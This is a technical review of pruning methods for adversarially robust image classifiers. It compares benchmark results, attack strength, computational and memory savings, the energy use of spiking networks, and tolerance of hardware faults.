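Whether the table shows that pruning adds robustness depends on the choice of checkpoint. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ leads the dense network by 5.66 points at the end of training but trails it by 0.22 at the best checkpoints. Stopping the dense network early therefore gives almost all the benefit of sparsity. At 80% sparsity, Flying Bird+ leads by 0.60 points at the best checkpoint, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet it trails by 0.27 and 0.48.

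Chen and colleagues emphasise the gap between training and test accuracy, which Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity reduced from 38.82 to 15.16 points. At most 5.66 points of that reduction come from higher test accuracy, and the rest comes from lower accuracy on the training images. The smaller dense network had the narrowest gap, 13.86 points, but also the lowest robust accuracy at its best checkpoint.

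The comparison with the smaller dense network is better evidence for pruning. Flying Bird scored 4.16 points higher than that network at the best checkpoint, with the same number of weights. Random pruning scored barely higher than the smaller network, so the advantage depends on which connections remain.

Robust overfitting could also have inflated ANP-VS's lead if Madaan and colleagues tested their dense baseline late in training. Their dense VGG-16 scored 49.85% under PGD. Chen and colleagues' dense VGG-16 scored 48.33% at its best checkpoint and 42.73% at the end of training. The ANP-VS baseline therefore doesn't look badly overfitted, though the comparison is rough because the two groups trained differently.

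Chen and colleagues also tested whether the mask has to come from adversarial training. Their Robust Bird method trains a dense network for a few epochs, removes the smallest weights once the mask has nearly stopped changing, and then trains the sparse network adversarially. On CIFAR-100 at 90% and 95% sparsity, robust accuracy was up to 1.27 points higher with masks found during ordinary training than with masks found during adversarial training. So magnitude pruning, at least, can find an equally good mask without adversarial training.

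### The adversarial pruning benchmark

Piras and colleagues drew the 26 methods in their survey from more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness. The original papers tested only nine of the methods with AutoAttack, although a few of the papers predate AutoAttack. They tested the other 17 mainly with PGD.

ANP-VS is not among the 26 methods, although it too learns its mask on adversarial examples. Bayesian connectivity sampling is on the list, but Piras and colleagues could not fix its code or extend it to their networks. The benchmark therefore has no results for any Bayesian method.

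They counted 11 usable implementations, although their tables list ten methods. Four of those ten can also remove whole filters. They pruned ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then ran AutoAttack on the full test sets with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The original HYDRA experiments used extra training data, which they left out to make the comparison fair.

The table lists clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Sparsity is the share of individual weights removed. The last three methods have no figures for a dense network because they don't start from a fully trained robust network.

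| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
| ADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| MAD | 80.27 / 43.50 | 73.67 / 41.10 | 58.90 / 29.26 |
| Flying Bird | – | 80.69 / 46.49 | 75.40 / 42.02 |
| Robust Bird | – | 78.16 / 43.35 | 69.36 / 37.08 |
| TwinRep | – | 76.37 / 42.93 | 64.97 / 36.10 |

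At 90% sparsity, the four methods with a dense counterpart lost between 0.74 and 4.08 points of robust accuracy. This is evidence that pruning preserves robustness but does not increase it. ADMM lost the least but started from a weaker dense network, and its pruned network was less robust than HARP's. The figures for MAD are probably too low, because Piras and colleagues got results about 5 points below its published ones on CIFAR-10.

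At 99% sparsity, HARP lost nothing further compared with 90%, while HYDRA, ADMM and TwinRep each lost between 4 and 7 points, and MAD lost nearly 12.

A few pruned networks beat their dense versions. HYDRA's VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.78% to 43.81% at 90% sparsity, then fell to 42.61% at 95%. The largest gains came from HARP's ResNet-18 on SVHN, which rose from 42.08% to 45.39% at 90% sparsity and 45.95% at 95%. When Piras and colleagues reran HARP for the S2AP paper, the dense network again scored 42.08%, but the pruned one scored 40.14% at 90% sparsity. The gain evidently depends on how the pruned network is trained as well as on pruning.

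The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. In their survey, Piras and colleagues used an attack that finds the smallest change needed to fool the network on each image, which let them plot robust accuracy against the budget. Among HARP, HYDRA and Flying Bird, HARP was the most robust at small budgets and HYDRA at large ones. Flying Bird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget most papers use.

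### Different rates for different layers

HARP and Flying Bird were the only methods to keep more than 40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 99% of the weights removed. Piras and colleagues suggest this is because both methods adjust the sparsity of each layer.

A uniform pruning rate can do a lot of harm because some layers, such as the first, have few weights to lose. In a common version of ResNet-18 for small images, the first layer has 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 weights. Removing 99% leaves 17 weights, so at least 47 of the 64 filters have none left, and every later layer depends on what remains. Removing the same number of weights from one of the last layers, which have more than two million each, would make almost no difference.

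Piras and colleagues tested how well layer-wise pruning rates work without a learned mask. They pruned by magnitude, first at a uniform rate and then at rates set by LAMP. LAMP scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of all the weights in its layer that are at least as large, then removes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so LAMP never empties a layer. Calculating the scores needs no training. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

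| Network and layer rates | 90% of weights removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, uniform | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| ResNet-18, LAMP | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| VGG-16, uniform | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |
| VGG-16, LAMP | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |

With ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, LAMP beat five of the ten methods in the benchmark, including TwinRep and MAD, and came within 0.3 points of ADMM. Most of the original papers did not compare their methods with plain magnitude pruning, so they could not show how much their more elaborate ways of choosing weights had helped.

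### Whole filters against single weights

Removing whole filters usually reduced robustness more than removing the same share of individual weights. At 90% sparsity with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HARP had 41.59% robust accuracy when it removed filters and 45.40% when it removed weights. The corresponding figures for ADMM were 37.30% and 43.68%. TwinRep was the exception, with 44.30% for filters and 42.93% for weights.

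If the first percentage counts filters, removing 90% of them in two successive layers leaves only 1% of the weights between those layers, so it may be fairer to compare filter pruning with removing 99% of single weights. In that comparison, ADMM's two versions score almost the same (37.30% and 37.21%), TwinRep does 8.2 points better when it prunes filters, and HARP still does better when it prunes single weights.

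ANP-VS removed 76.5% of the units in its VGG-16, so the closest benchmark results are for VGG-16 with 75% of its structures removed. At that level, HARP fell from 45.09% for the dense network to 39.14%, and ADMM fell from 41.59% to 37.74%. TwinRep had the best result, 42.77%, but no dense network for comparison. ANP-VS's reported gain of 3.96 points over its pretrained baseline is therefore unusual. It could be due to a better method, a weaker attack or a difference in training, and the benchmark results are not enough to tell which.

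### Flattening the loss around the scores

Score-based methods such as HYDRA and HARP can be unstable near the cutoff. If the scores on either side of it are 0.501 and 0.500, a shift of 0.002 in one of them changes the mask. S2AP, which stands for score-space sharpness-aware adversarial pruning, looks for scores whose loss stays low even after the worst small shift:

minimise over s: max over z of L̂(θ ⊙ M(s + z, k)), with ‖z_l‖ ≤ γ · ‖s_l‖ in every layer l

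L̂ is the average adversarial loss, z is the shift in the scores, and γ limits the shift to between 0.1% and 0.75% of the size of a layer's scores. Each update has four steps:

1. Generate adversarial examples for the network with its current mask.
2. Take one gradient step on z to raise the loss, and shrink the result in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
3. Compute the gradient at s + z and use it to update the scores.
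4. Subtract z again.

The mask search lasts 20 epochs and uses S2AP in the last 15. Fine-tuning then uses adversarial weight perturbation, which applies the same idea to the surviving weights.

Piras and colleagues added S2AP to HARP and HYDRA and tested each on three networks at four levels of sparsity. On CIFAR-10, S2AP raised AutoAttack accuracy in 23 of the 24 combinations. The gains averaged 0.7 points and reached at most 1.3, and many were smaller than the standard deviation of the results. On SVHN, it helped in 20 of 24 combinations, but the changes ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 11.2. Piras and colleagues chose γ for each network and dataset by its robust accuracy, which gave S2AP some advantage over the unmodified methods.

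The original methods did not use weight perturbation in fine-tuning, so the final results reflect changes to both the mask and the fine-tuning. To isolate the mask's effect, Piras and colleagues also measured each network before fine-tuning. The S2AP mask was better in 21 of 24 cases on CIFAR-10. With HARP at 99% sparsity on VGG-16, it raised robust accuracy from 24.22% to 36.41%. Fine-tuning then almost closed the gap, bringing the two networks to 41.38% and 42.04%, so a good mask seems to matter most when the weights can't adapt to it.

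Perturbing the weights instead of the scores during the search did not work. For HARP on ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity, it gave 47.32% before fine-tuning, compared with 48.88% for the unmodified search and 49.55% for S2AP. Piras and colleagues also found that S2AP's mask changed less during the search, which they suggest may contribute to its advantage.

Fine-tuning did not always help. On SVHN, HARP's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity scored 49.04% before fine-tuning and 40.14% afterwards. Barsbey and colleagues had also found that robustness can fall when a pruned network trains further, though robust overfitting could cause such a drop too.

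The CIFAR-10 results are again relevant to the two claims about pruning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent. The pruned networks have had 90% of their individual weights removed.

| Network | Dense | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.55 / 49.36 | 81.62 / 49.47 | 82.10 / 50.34 |
| VGG-16 | 80.18 / 45.09 | 80.54 / 45.53 | 78.64 / 46.26 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 83.68 / 50.12 | 82.02 / 50.52 | 82.31 / 51.83 |

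All six pruned networks are slightly more robust than their dense versions. But the dense networks trained for 100 epochs, while the pruned ones had another 20 epochs of mask search and 100 of fine-tuning. The S2AP networks were also trained with weight perturbation, which can make dense networks more robust too. Giving the dense networks the same further training would show whether pruning itself improves robustness.

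The table also conflicts with the benchmark, in which HARP lost 4.08 points on ResNet-18 at the same sparsity. The dense networks in the two tests were almost equally robust, so the difference must have arisen during pruning or fine-tuning. The S2AP experiments all used TRADES, which tends to raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. HARP's pruned network in the benchmark had 1.76 points more clean accuracy and 4.07 points less robust accuracy than the one in the S2AP paper, which is consistent with a difference in the training loss. Some of the robustness that appears to be lost to pruning in the benchmark may therefore be lost because of the fine-tuning recipe.

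In the same paper, the robust scratch ticket method learns mask scores on adversarial examples for a network with random weights, which it never updates. A ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights removed this way classified 69.32% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 34.42% under AutoAttack. The method scored 14.31% in the benchmark, where Piras and colleagues reported falling about 15 points short of its published results. Differences of this size between two runs of one method make small leads in these tables hard to interpret.

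### ImageNet and transformers

Pruning preserved much less robustness on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the S2AP experiments, a dense ResNet-50 had 60.25% clean accuracy and 36.82% under AutoAttack. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracy of the pruned versions.

| Weights removed | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33.01% | 34.60% | 29.71% | 31.11% |
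| 90% | 24.05% | 25.61% | 20.13% | 24.23% |
| 95% | 21.12% | 22.07% | 16.43% | 17.93% |
| 99% | 12.92% | 15.75% | 11.40% | 12.67% |

Removing 90% of the weights with HARP caused a loss of 12.8 points here, but no loss on CIFAR-10. The survey's own ImageNet test gave similar results at that sparsity, 23.35% for HARP and 21.36% for HYDRA. A harder task probably needs more of the weights. The ImageNet networks also had only 10 epochs of pruning and 25 of fine-tuning, so longer training might recover part of the loss.

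S2AP improved every ImageNet result by 0.95 to 4.1 points. These gains were larger than those on CIFAR-10, but the heavily pruned networks still fell well short of the dense one.

In their survey, Piras and colleagues noted that research on robust vision transformers had not yet been combined with research on pruning them. The S2AP paper includes what they believe is the first experiment to combine the two. They used HYDRA to prune a small eight-layer transformer on CIFAR-10, removing weights from every linear layer except the one that computes the class scores. They left out HARP because its method for learning each layer's pruning rate does not carry over directly to transformers.

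With 20% of the weights removed, the transformer had 63.93% clean accuracy and 26.45% under AutoAttack. S2AP raised these to 64.53% and 27.85%. At the highest sparsity, which the paper gives as 60% in the text and 50% in the table, robust accuracy was 24.71% without S2AP and 25.86% with it. Removing the additional 30 or 40% of the weights therefore lowered robust accuracy by less than two points. The results don't show how much removing the first 20% reduced it, because the paper's table of dense networks omits the transformer. Convolutional networks tolerated far higher sparsities on the same dataset. Factors other than pruning, such as how to train a robust transformer on small images, may limit accuracy more than the mask does.

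### How much PGD overstated robustness

The benchmark also shows how far published results can drop under a stronger test. For ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights removed, the original TwinRep paper reported 49.30% robust accuracy under PGD, while Piras and colleagues measured 42.93% under AutoAttack, a difference of 6.37 points and the largest they found. Flying Bird's accuracy fell by 4.48 points, from 50.97% to 46.49%, and ADMM's results fell by between 1.70 and 5.08 points.

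The gap between the published and retested results comes partly from the attack and partly from differences in training, because Piras and colleagues pruned and trained the networks again. Sparsity also differed in some comparisons. They compared ADMM's published results at 93.75% sparsity with their own at 90%, which should have favoured the retest.

An overestimate of this size would not by itself erase ANP-VS's lead, because the baseline's score would fall too. If AutoAttack lowered both CIFAR-10 scores by 6.37 points, ANP-VS would score 49.84% and pretrained adversarial training 45.88%, still a lead of 3.96 points. AutoAttack would have to lower ANP-VS's score by 3.96 points more than the baseline's to erase that lead.

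Networks with similar training can lose similar amounts of accuracy under a stronger attack. In Li, Qiu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison of HYDRA and connectivity sampling, replacing 50-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of all eight networks by 3.9 to 4.9 points, at both 90% and 99% sparsity. If the drops varied this little between ANP-VS and the methods it was compared with, ANP-VS would keep most of its lead.

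An earlier retest gives more reason for doubt. *Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023) used an extended version of AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to test HYDRA, ADMM and ATMC, a method that combines pruning with other forms of compression. The table gives the reported robust accuracy, then the AutoAttack result.

| Method and network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
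| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.78 / 38.20 | 43.24 / 36.30 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 41.83 / 36.90 | 42.75 / 35.70 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 43.37 / 44.07 | 44.17 / 43.00 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 43.56 / 40.50 | 43.96 / 38.20 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 55.20 / 52.80 | 54.20 / 50.90 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 49.50 / 46.70 | 48.70 / 45.10 |

Robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for every network except ADMM's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity. That network's apparent gain of 0.70 points is well within the sampling error of about 1.6 points for 1,000 images. For each of the six networks, the drop was between 0.8 and 2.7 points larger at 95% sparsity than at 90%. If PGD generally overestimates robustness more for sparser networks, it did so more for ANP-VS than for its dense baseline, and the true lead is smaller than 3.96 points. If the two overestimates differed by 2.7 points, the lead would be about 1.3.

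### Which images a pruned network loses

*Samples on Thin Ice* also examines how pruning changes individual predictions. Piras and colleagues attacked the dense network to find the smallest change to each test image that would alter the network's answer. The size of that change estimates the image's distance from the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. They then compared the dense and pruned networks' answers on the unaltered images.

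For HYDRA's WideResNet at 90% sparsity, the dense and pruned networks were both right on 82.18% of the images and both wrong on 13.14%. Pruning introduced errors on 3.17% and corrected errors on 1.51%. For ADMM's ResNet-18 at the same sparsity, pruning introduced errors on 3.71% and corrected errors on 5.04%. Pruning can therefore change the answers on more images than a small change in overall accuracy suggests.

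The lost images were mostly those closest to the dense network's boundary. Piras and colleagues paired images that pruning had lost with images that both networks classified correctly, and calculated how often the lost image was closer to the boundary. Across the 12 pruned networks, it was closer in 89% to 96% of pairs, where 50% would mean no relationship. Corrected images also tended to be closer to the boundary than images that stayed wrong, but the relationship was weaker, at 64% to 80%.

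This pattern suggests that pruning shifts the boundary slightly and leaves most of the network's behaviour unchanged. The pattern may not be specific to pruning, since any small change to a network should affect the images nearest its boundary first. Comparing two dense networks from separate training runs would show how much of the pattern is due to pruning.

The experiment counts errors on unaltered images, but the same reasoning applies to robust accuracy. Suppose an image lies 9/255 from the dense network's boundary, so it survives an attack with a budget of 8/255. If pruning moves the boundary 2/255 closer, the attack succeeds. An image 20/255 away stays safe, and one 3/255 away was already vulnerable. The images that pruning makes vulnerable should therefore be those that were just beyond the attack's reach in the dense network. Piras and colleagues propose weighting training images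 according to their distance from the boundary, but they did not test whether this would preserve more robustness.

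## What pruning saves in memory, computation and training time

Pruned networks usually lose a little robustness, so the case for pruning depends largely on what it saves. The savings can be measured in four ways: number of parameters, memory, arithmetic operations per image, and time. Pruning can reduce one of these by a factor of ten while barely changing another.

### One layer pruned in two ways

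In a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 128 output channels, 3 × 3 filters and 16 × 16 output maps, removing half the input channels and half the output channels leaves a quarter of the weights. Removing 75% of the weights individually leaves the same number, but the layer keeps its original shape.

| | Dense layer | Half of all channels removed | 75% of single weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
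| Non-zero weights | 147,456 | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| Values in the output maps | 32,768 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Multiplications in standard software | 37.7 million | 9.4 million | 37.7 million |

Standard software still multiplies by the zeros. Storing only the non-zero weights saves space, but the file must also record their positions. With 32 bits per stored weight and one extra bit per original position to mark whether its weight is non-zero, the layer in the third column takes 28% of its dense size rather than 25%.

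Skipping the zeros during computation is harder, because the processor has to fetch scattered values from memory. Since 2020, Nvidia's data-centre processors have been able to skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, with two in every group of four weights. This at most doubles the rate of multiplication, so a network with 99% of its weights removed gains no more from it than one with 50% removed.

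Madaan and colleagues say they remove whole neurons and filters partly because scattered zeros don't speed up computation in practice. Yet of the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues survey, 13 remove only single weights, eight can remove either weights or larger structures, and five remove only structures.

Even removing whole channels may reduce running time by less than it reduces the operation count, because moving data also takes time and a processor built for large layers may sit partly idle on small ones. Madaan and colleagues counted operations but did not time their networks, so the actual speedup of ANP-VS is unknown.

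### The reported savings of ANP-VS

The table gives the savings at the settings for which Madaan and colleagues report accuracy. "Memory left" is their own measure of the pruned network's memory, as a share of the dense network's.

| Dataset and network | Units removed | Memory left | Reduction in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5-Caffe | 84.16% | 6.81% | 10.57 times |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 76.53% | 12.27% | 2.41 times |
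| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 66.80% | 16.74% | 2.02 times |

An earlier version of their paper gave slightly smaller savings on CIFAR-10, with 12.57% of the memory left and 2.31 times fewer operations.

Bayesian pruning on clean images saved almost as much computation, with 9.68, 2.34 and 1.95 times fewer operations on the three datasets. Training the mask against an attacker therefore did not reduce compression. The adversarially trained Bayesian network, by contrast, needed twice the memory and twice the operations of a dense network, because it stores a mean and a spread for every weight.

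Madaan and colleagues report no saving in memory or operations from ADMM pruning, although it removed at least 75% of the weights on every dataset. This is reasonable for operations in standard software, but it understates the saving in storage, since a network with 75% of its weights removed could fit in about 28% of the original space. ANP-VS would still produce a smaller network, but the difference would be much less than in their table.

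### Why removing most units saves only half the work

On CIFAR-100, ANP-VS removed two thirds of the units but only half of the operations. The difference comes from how many channels it left in each layer, which Madaan and colleagues list in their supplement. The operation counts below follow from those numbers and the standard VGG-16 layout for small images.

| Convolutional layers | Map size | Channels before | Channels after | Multiplications before | Multiplications after |
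|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 32 × 32 | 64, 64 | 60, 64 | 39.5 million | 37.0 million |
| 3–4 | 16 × 16 | 128, 128 | 126, 122 | 56.6 million | 54.0 million |
| 5–7 | 8 × 8 | 256, 256, 256 | 235, 185, 77 | 94.4 million | 49.8 million |
| 8–10 | 4 × 4 | 512, 512, 512 | 128, 101, 17 | 94.4 million | 3.5 million |
| 11–13 | 2 × 2 | 512, 512, 512 | 165, 177, 35 | 28.3 million | 1.4 million |

The mask removed most of the channels in the last six convolutional layers and almost none in the first four. The pruned network needs about 2.15 times fewer multiplications, close to the reported 2.02. The first four layers account for 62% of the remaining multiplications, so even if the later layers needed none, the saving could not exceed 3.4 times.

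A filter in an early layer has few weights but applies them at many positions. In the dense network, a channel in layer 2 involves 1,728 weights and about 885,000 multiplications, counting both the layer that computes it and the layer that takes it as input. A channel in layer 12 involves 9,216 weights but only about 37,000 multiplications. Removing the layer 12 channel therefore saves about five times as many weights but only about 1/24 as much computation. The KL penalty is the same for both channels, so the objective does not favour pruning the channels that use the most computation.

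One remedy is to penalize early layers more heavily, as Lee and colleagues did for LeNet-5-Caffe. ANP-VS reduced that network's first layer from 20 filters to 7 and its second from 50 to 21, which is why the saving is much larger on MNIST than on the other datasets.

The saving in multiplications may be smaller than reported. The listed counts of 7, 21, 147 and 46 units imply about 6.7 times fewer multiplications, not 10.57. The earlier version of the ANP-VS paper gave the same four counts for the network without the vulnerability penalty, with a reported saving of 6.81 times. The final version probably reused these counts under a new label.

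In the supplement's CIFAR-100 results, adversarial training hardly changed how many channels each convolutional layer kept. Bayesian pruning on clean images left 62, 64, 128, 123, 244, 203, 84, 130, 95, 18, 152, 157 and 32 channels in the 13 convolutional layers, and the counts for ANP-VS, which uses adversarial training, are very close. The only large difference is in the fully connected layer before the class scores, which kept 101 units after clean training and 45 after adversarial training.

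### What the memory figure measures

Madaan and colleagues define memory as the space needed to store hidden feature maps while the network runs. Their figures do not fit this definition. Keeping 12.27% of the channels in every layer would reduce the feature maps to 12.27% of their original size, but it would also cut operations by a factor of more than 60, while the reported factor is 2.41.

By the CIFAR-100 counts, the pruned network has 10.6% of the dense network's weights but still stores 82% of its feature values, because the early layers produce the largest maps and kept nearly all their channels. The reported figure of 16.74% matches neither percentage, though it is much closer to the share of weights.

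Lee and colleagues also report a memory figure. For their fully connected MNIST network it is 2.97%, close to the 2.94% of weights that the pruned network keeps. The pruned network keeps 16.7% of the original unit values, so the figure doesn't measure feature maps either. But weights alone don't explain the 7.85% reported for their LeNet-5-Caffe, which kept 2.6% of its weights. The formula may combine weights with something else.

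How much memory pruning saves depends on how many images the network processes at once. At four bytes per number, the weights of the dense CIFAR-100 network take 60 megabytes and the feature maps for one image take 1.1 megabytes. Pruning reduces these to 6.4 and 0.9 megabytes, a large saving for a device that classifies one image at a time. If a program stored all the feature maps for a batch of 64 images, they would take 71 megabytes before pruning and 58 afterwards, so the total for weights and feature maps would fall by only about half.

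### How far the mask can shrink the network

The designer controls the size of the network through β, the weight on the KL penalty. In an experiment on clean images, Lee and colleagues raised β from 1 to 8 for LeNet-5-Caffe. The reduction in operations grew from 4.55-fold to 13.77-fold, and the error rose from 0.59% to 0.86%.

Madaan and colleagues varied β in the same way during adversarial training. On both CIFAR datasets, their method had higher robust accuracy than dense adversarial training until it had removed about 80% of the units. That figure is approximate because they tested only five values of β for each architecture. Beyond that point, clean and robust accuracy both fell, which they attribute to reduced capacity and the loss of features that had helped the network resist attack.

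The CIFAR-10 network with 76.53% of its units removed is therefore already close to the limit, and a much smaller network would probably lose the gain in robustness. This fits with what Li and colleagues later complained about, that ANP-VS performs poorly at high pruning ratios, although removing 80% of the channels in two successive layers already removes 96% of the weights between them.

### The cost of training

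Pruning for robustness increases the computation needed for training. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so an attack with K steps adds K such pairs to every batch, and the weight update needs one more. With the ten steps that Madaan and colleagues used on the CIFAR datasets, adversarial training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. ANP-VS takes at least 12 times as much because it also runs the clean images through the network to compute the vulnerability penalty.

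Madaan and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, and ANP-VS starts from a network that has already been through ordinary training. The table gives the training computation for each method in ordinary epochs, assuming 200 epochs for each stage.

| Method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 200 | – | 200 |
| Adversarial training | – | 2,200 | 2,200 |
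| Pretrained adversarial training | 200 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| ANP-VS | 200 | 2,400 | 2,600 |

Training with ANP-VS thus takes about 18% more computation than plain adversarial training, which is already demanding. The smaller final network does not reduce this computation, because the channels are removed only at the end of training.

The pruned CIFAR-10 network would have to classify about 100 million images to save as much computation as the extra 400 epochs of training used. A backward pass needs roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so 400 epochs on 50,000 images equal about 60 million forward passes, and pruning saves 58.5% of a forward pass on each image the network classifies. The comparison matters less if training takes place in a data centre and the finished network has to fit on a small device.

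Methods that prune a finished robust network need more computation because they add a second run of adversarial training. For the HARP networks that Piras and colleagues tested alongside S2AP, mask search and fine-tuning raised the total from 100 epochs to 220. That is 2.2 times the computation used to train the dense network, if the attack is equally long throughout. Repeating the cycle of pruning and fine-tuning adds still more. The survey by Piras and colleagues lists 15 methods that prune after training, of which only three are listed as pruning in several rounds, and one of those three can also prune in a single step.

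Other methods need less computation. PwoA, one method in the survey, fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the outputs of the robust dense one instead of training it adversarially again. Methods that prune during training need only one run. Among these, Flying Bird and connectivity sampling keep the network sparse throughout, which could reduce the computation in every PGD step. But they remove individual weights, so the reduction requires hardware or software that can skip them.

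Schmolli and colleagues found that making a sparse, robust spiking network from a conventional one took 24.5 hours, compared with 40.6 hours for adversarially training an equally sparse spiking network from scratch. Both networks had 90% of their weights removed, so sparsity does not explain the saving. A spiking network has to process each image over eight time steps, and the faster method did most of its work before the conversion. Its last stage also used a single-step attack and lasted 80 epochs, while training from scratch took up to 350.

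### Energy in sparse spiking networks

Spiking networks can benefit from scattered zeros more easily than conventional ones. A unit that sends no spike causes no work in the next layer. A unit that does send one triggers an addition for each of its outgoing connections, and hardware that handles spikes one by one need not visit the missing connections. Schmolli and colleagues use this to estimate energy:

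E = Σₗ T · e · average over images of [ Σᵢ ψ_li · o_li ]

T is the number of time steps and e is the energy of one addition. o_li is 1 when unit i of layer l sends a spike and 0 otherwise, and ψ_li is the number of that unit's outgoing connections that remain after pruning. The table gives the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. In the "uniform" networks, pruning removed the same share of weights from every layer.

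| Network | Weights removed | Spikes per image | Energy saving over the dense spiking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 276,000 | – |
| Uniform | 50% | 304,000 | 1.50 times |
| Uniform | 70% | 308,000 | 2.42 times |
| Uniform | 90% | 317,000 | 6.12 times |
| Non-uniform | 90% | 302,000 | 2.15 times |
| Non-uniform | 95% | 307,000 | 3.10 times |
| Non-uniform | 99% | 314,000 | 8.61 times |

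Pruning made the networks spike more, by 15% in the uniform network at 90% sparsity, but energy use still fell because there were fewer connections. Removing 99% of the weights cut energy use only 8.6-fold. The figures imply that each spike in the 99% sparse network still reached about a tenth as many connections as in the dense one.

The likely reason is the same as for ANP-VS. A method that chooses each layer's sparsity tends to keep the weights of the small early layers, which are applied at the most positions. At 90% sparsity, the uniform network saved almost three times as much energy as the non-uniform one with the same number of weights. A designer with limited storage would still prefer the non-uniform mask, which performs much better at 99% sparsity. If energy is the tighter limit, a uniform mask at 90% might be better, because it saves nearly as much energy as the non-uniform one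 at 99% (84% against 88%) and retains more robustness.

These energy figures are estimates from counts of additions, not measurements on a chip. They leave out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory and to keep the chip running. They also compare spiking networks only with each other. Schmolli and colleagues did not estimate the saving over a conventional network, because they would have had to assume how much more energy a multiplication uses than an addition. They suggest that removing larger structures might suit hardware better, with some loss of robustness.

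### Faulty hardware

Pruned networks are well suited to small, low-power chips, whose memory can develop faults. A stuck-at-zero fault permanently sets a stored weight to zero. Pruning also sets weights to zero, but it chooses weights that matter little and then retrains the others, whereas faults occur at random and without retraining. One might expect faults to harm a pruned network more, since it has fewer weights to spare.

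Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested this on MNIST with a network of three convolutional layers. They trained it adversarially at a budget of 0.3, removed up to 80% of the weights by magnitude, and retrained it. Then they set a growing share of the surviving weights to zero in software. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

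| Weights pruned | PGD, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 60.5 ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5 | 80.9 ± 13.8 | 71.1 ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3 | 89.1 ± 7.0 | 79.0 ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 54.8 ± 17.8 |

Without faults, pruning hardly changed robust accuracy. When faults held 40% of the surviving weights at zero, the networks with 40% and 60% of their weights pruned did best, but the variation between runs is too large to establish that moderate pruning helps. The dense network's mean of 60.5% has a standard error of about 13 points. At 80% faults, every network's accuracy was close to chance.

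Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults, but with five runs and this much variation they could easily have missed a moderate effect, particularly at 80% pruning. Their fault rate is a share of the weights left after pruning, so a 40% rate leaves the dense network with 60% of its original weights and the most heavily pruned one with 12%. Comparing networks at equal rates is fair if each memory cell is equally likely to fail, in which case a smaller network has fewer cells that can fail.

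Adversarial training had a clearer effect than pruning. On clean images, the adversarially trained network began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the gap became noticeable beyond 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training puts the decision boundary where small weight changes easily disturb it, but they did not test this explanation. They simulated one small network, one easy dataset and one kind of fault, and plan to test other architectures and real neuromorphic chips.
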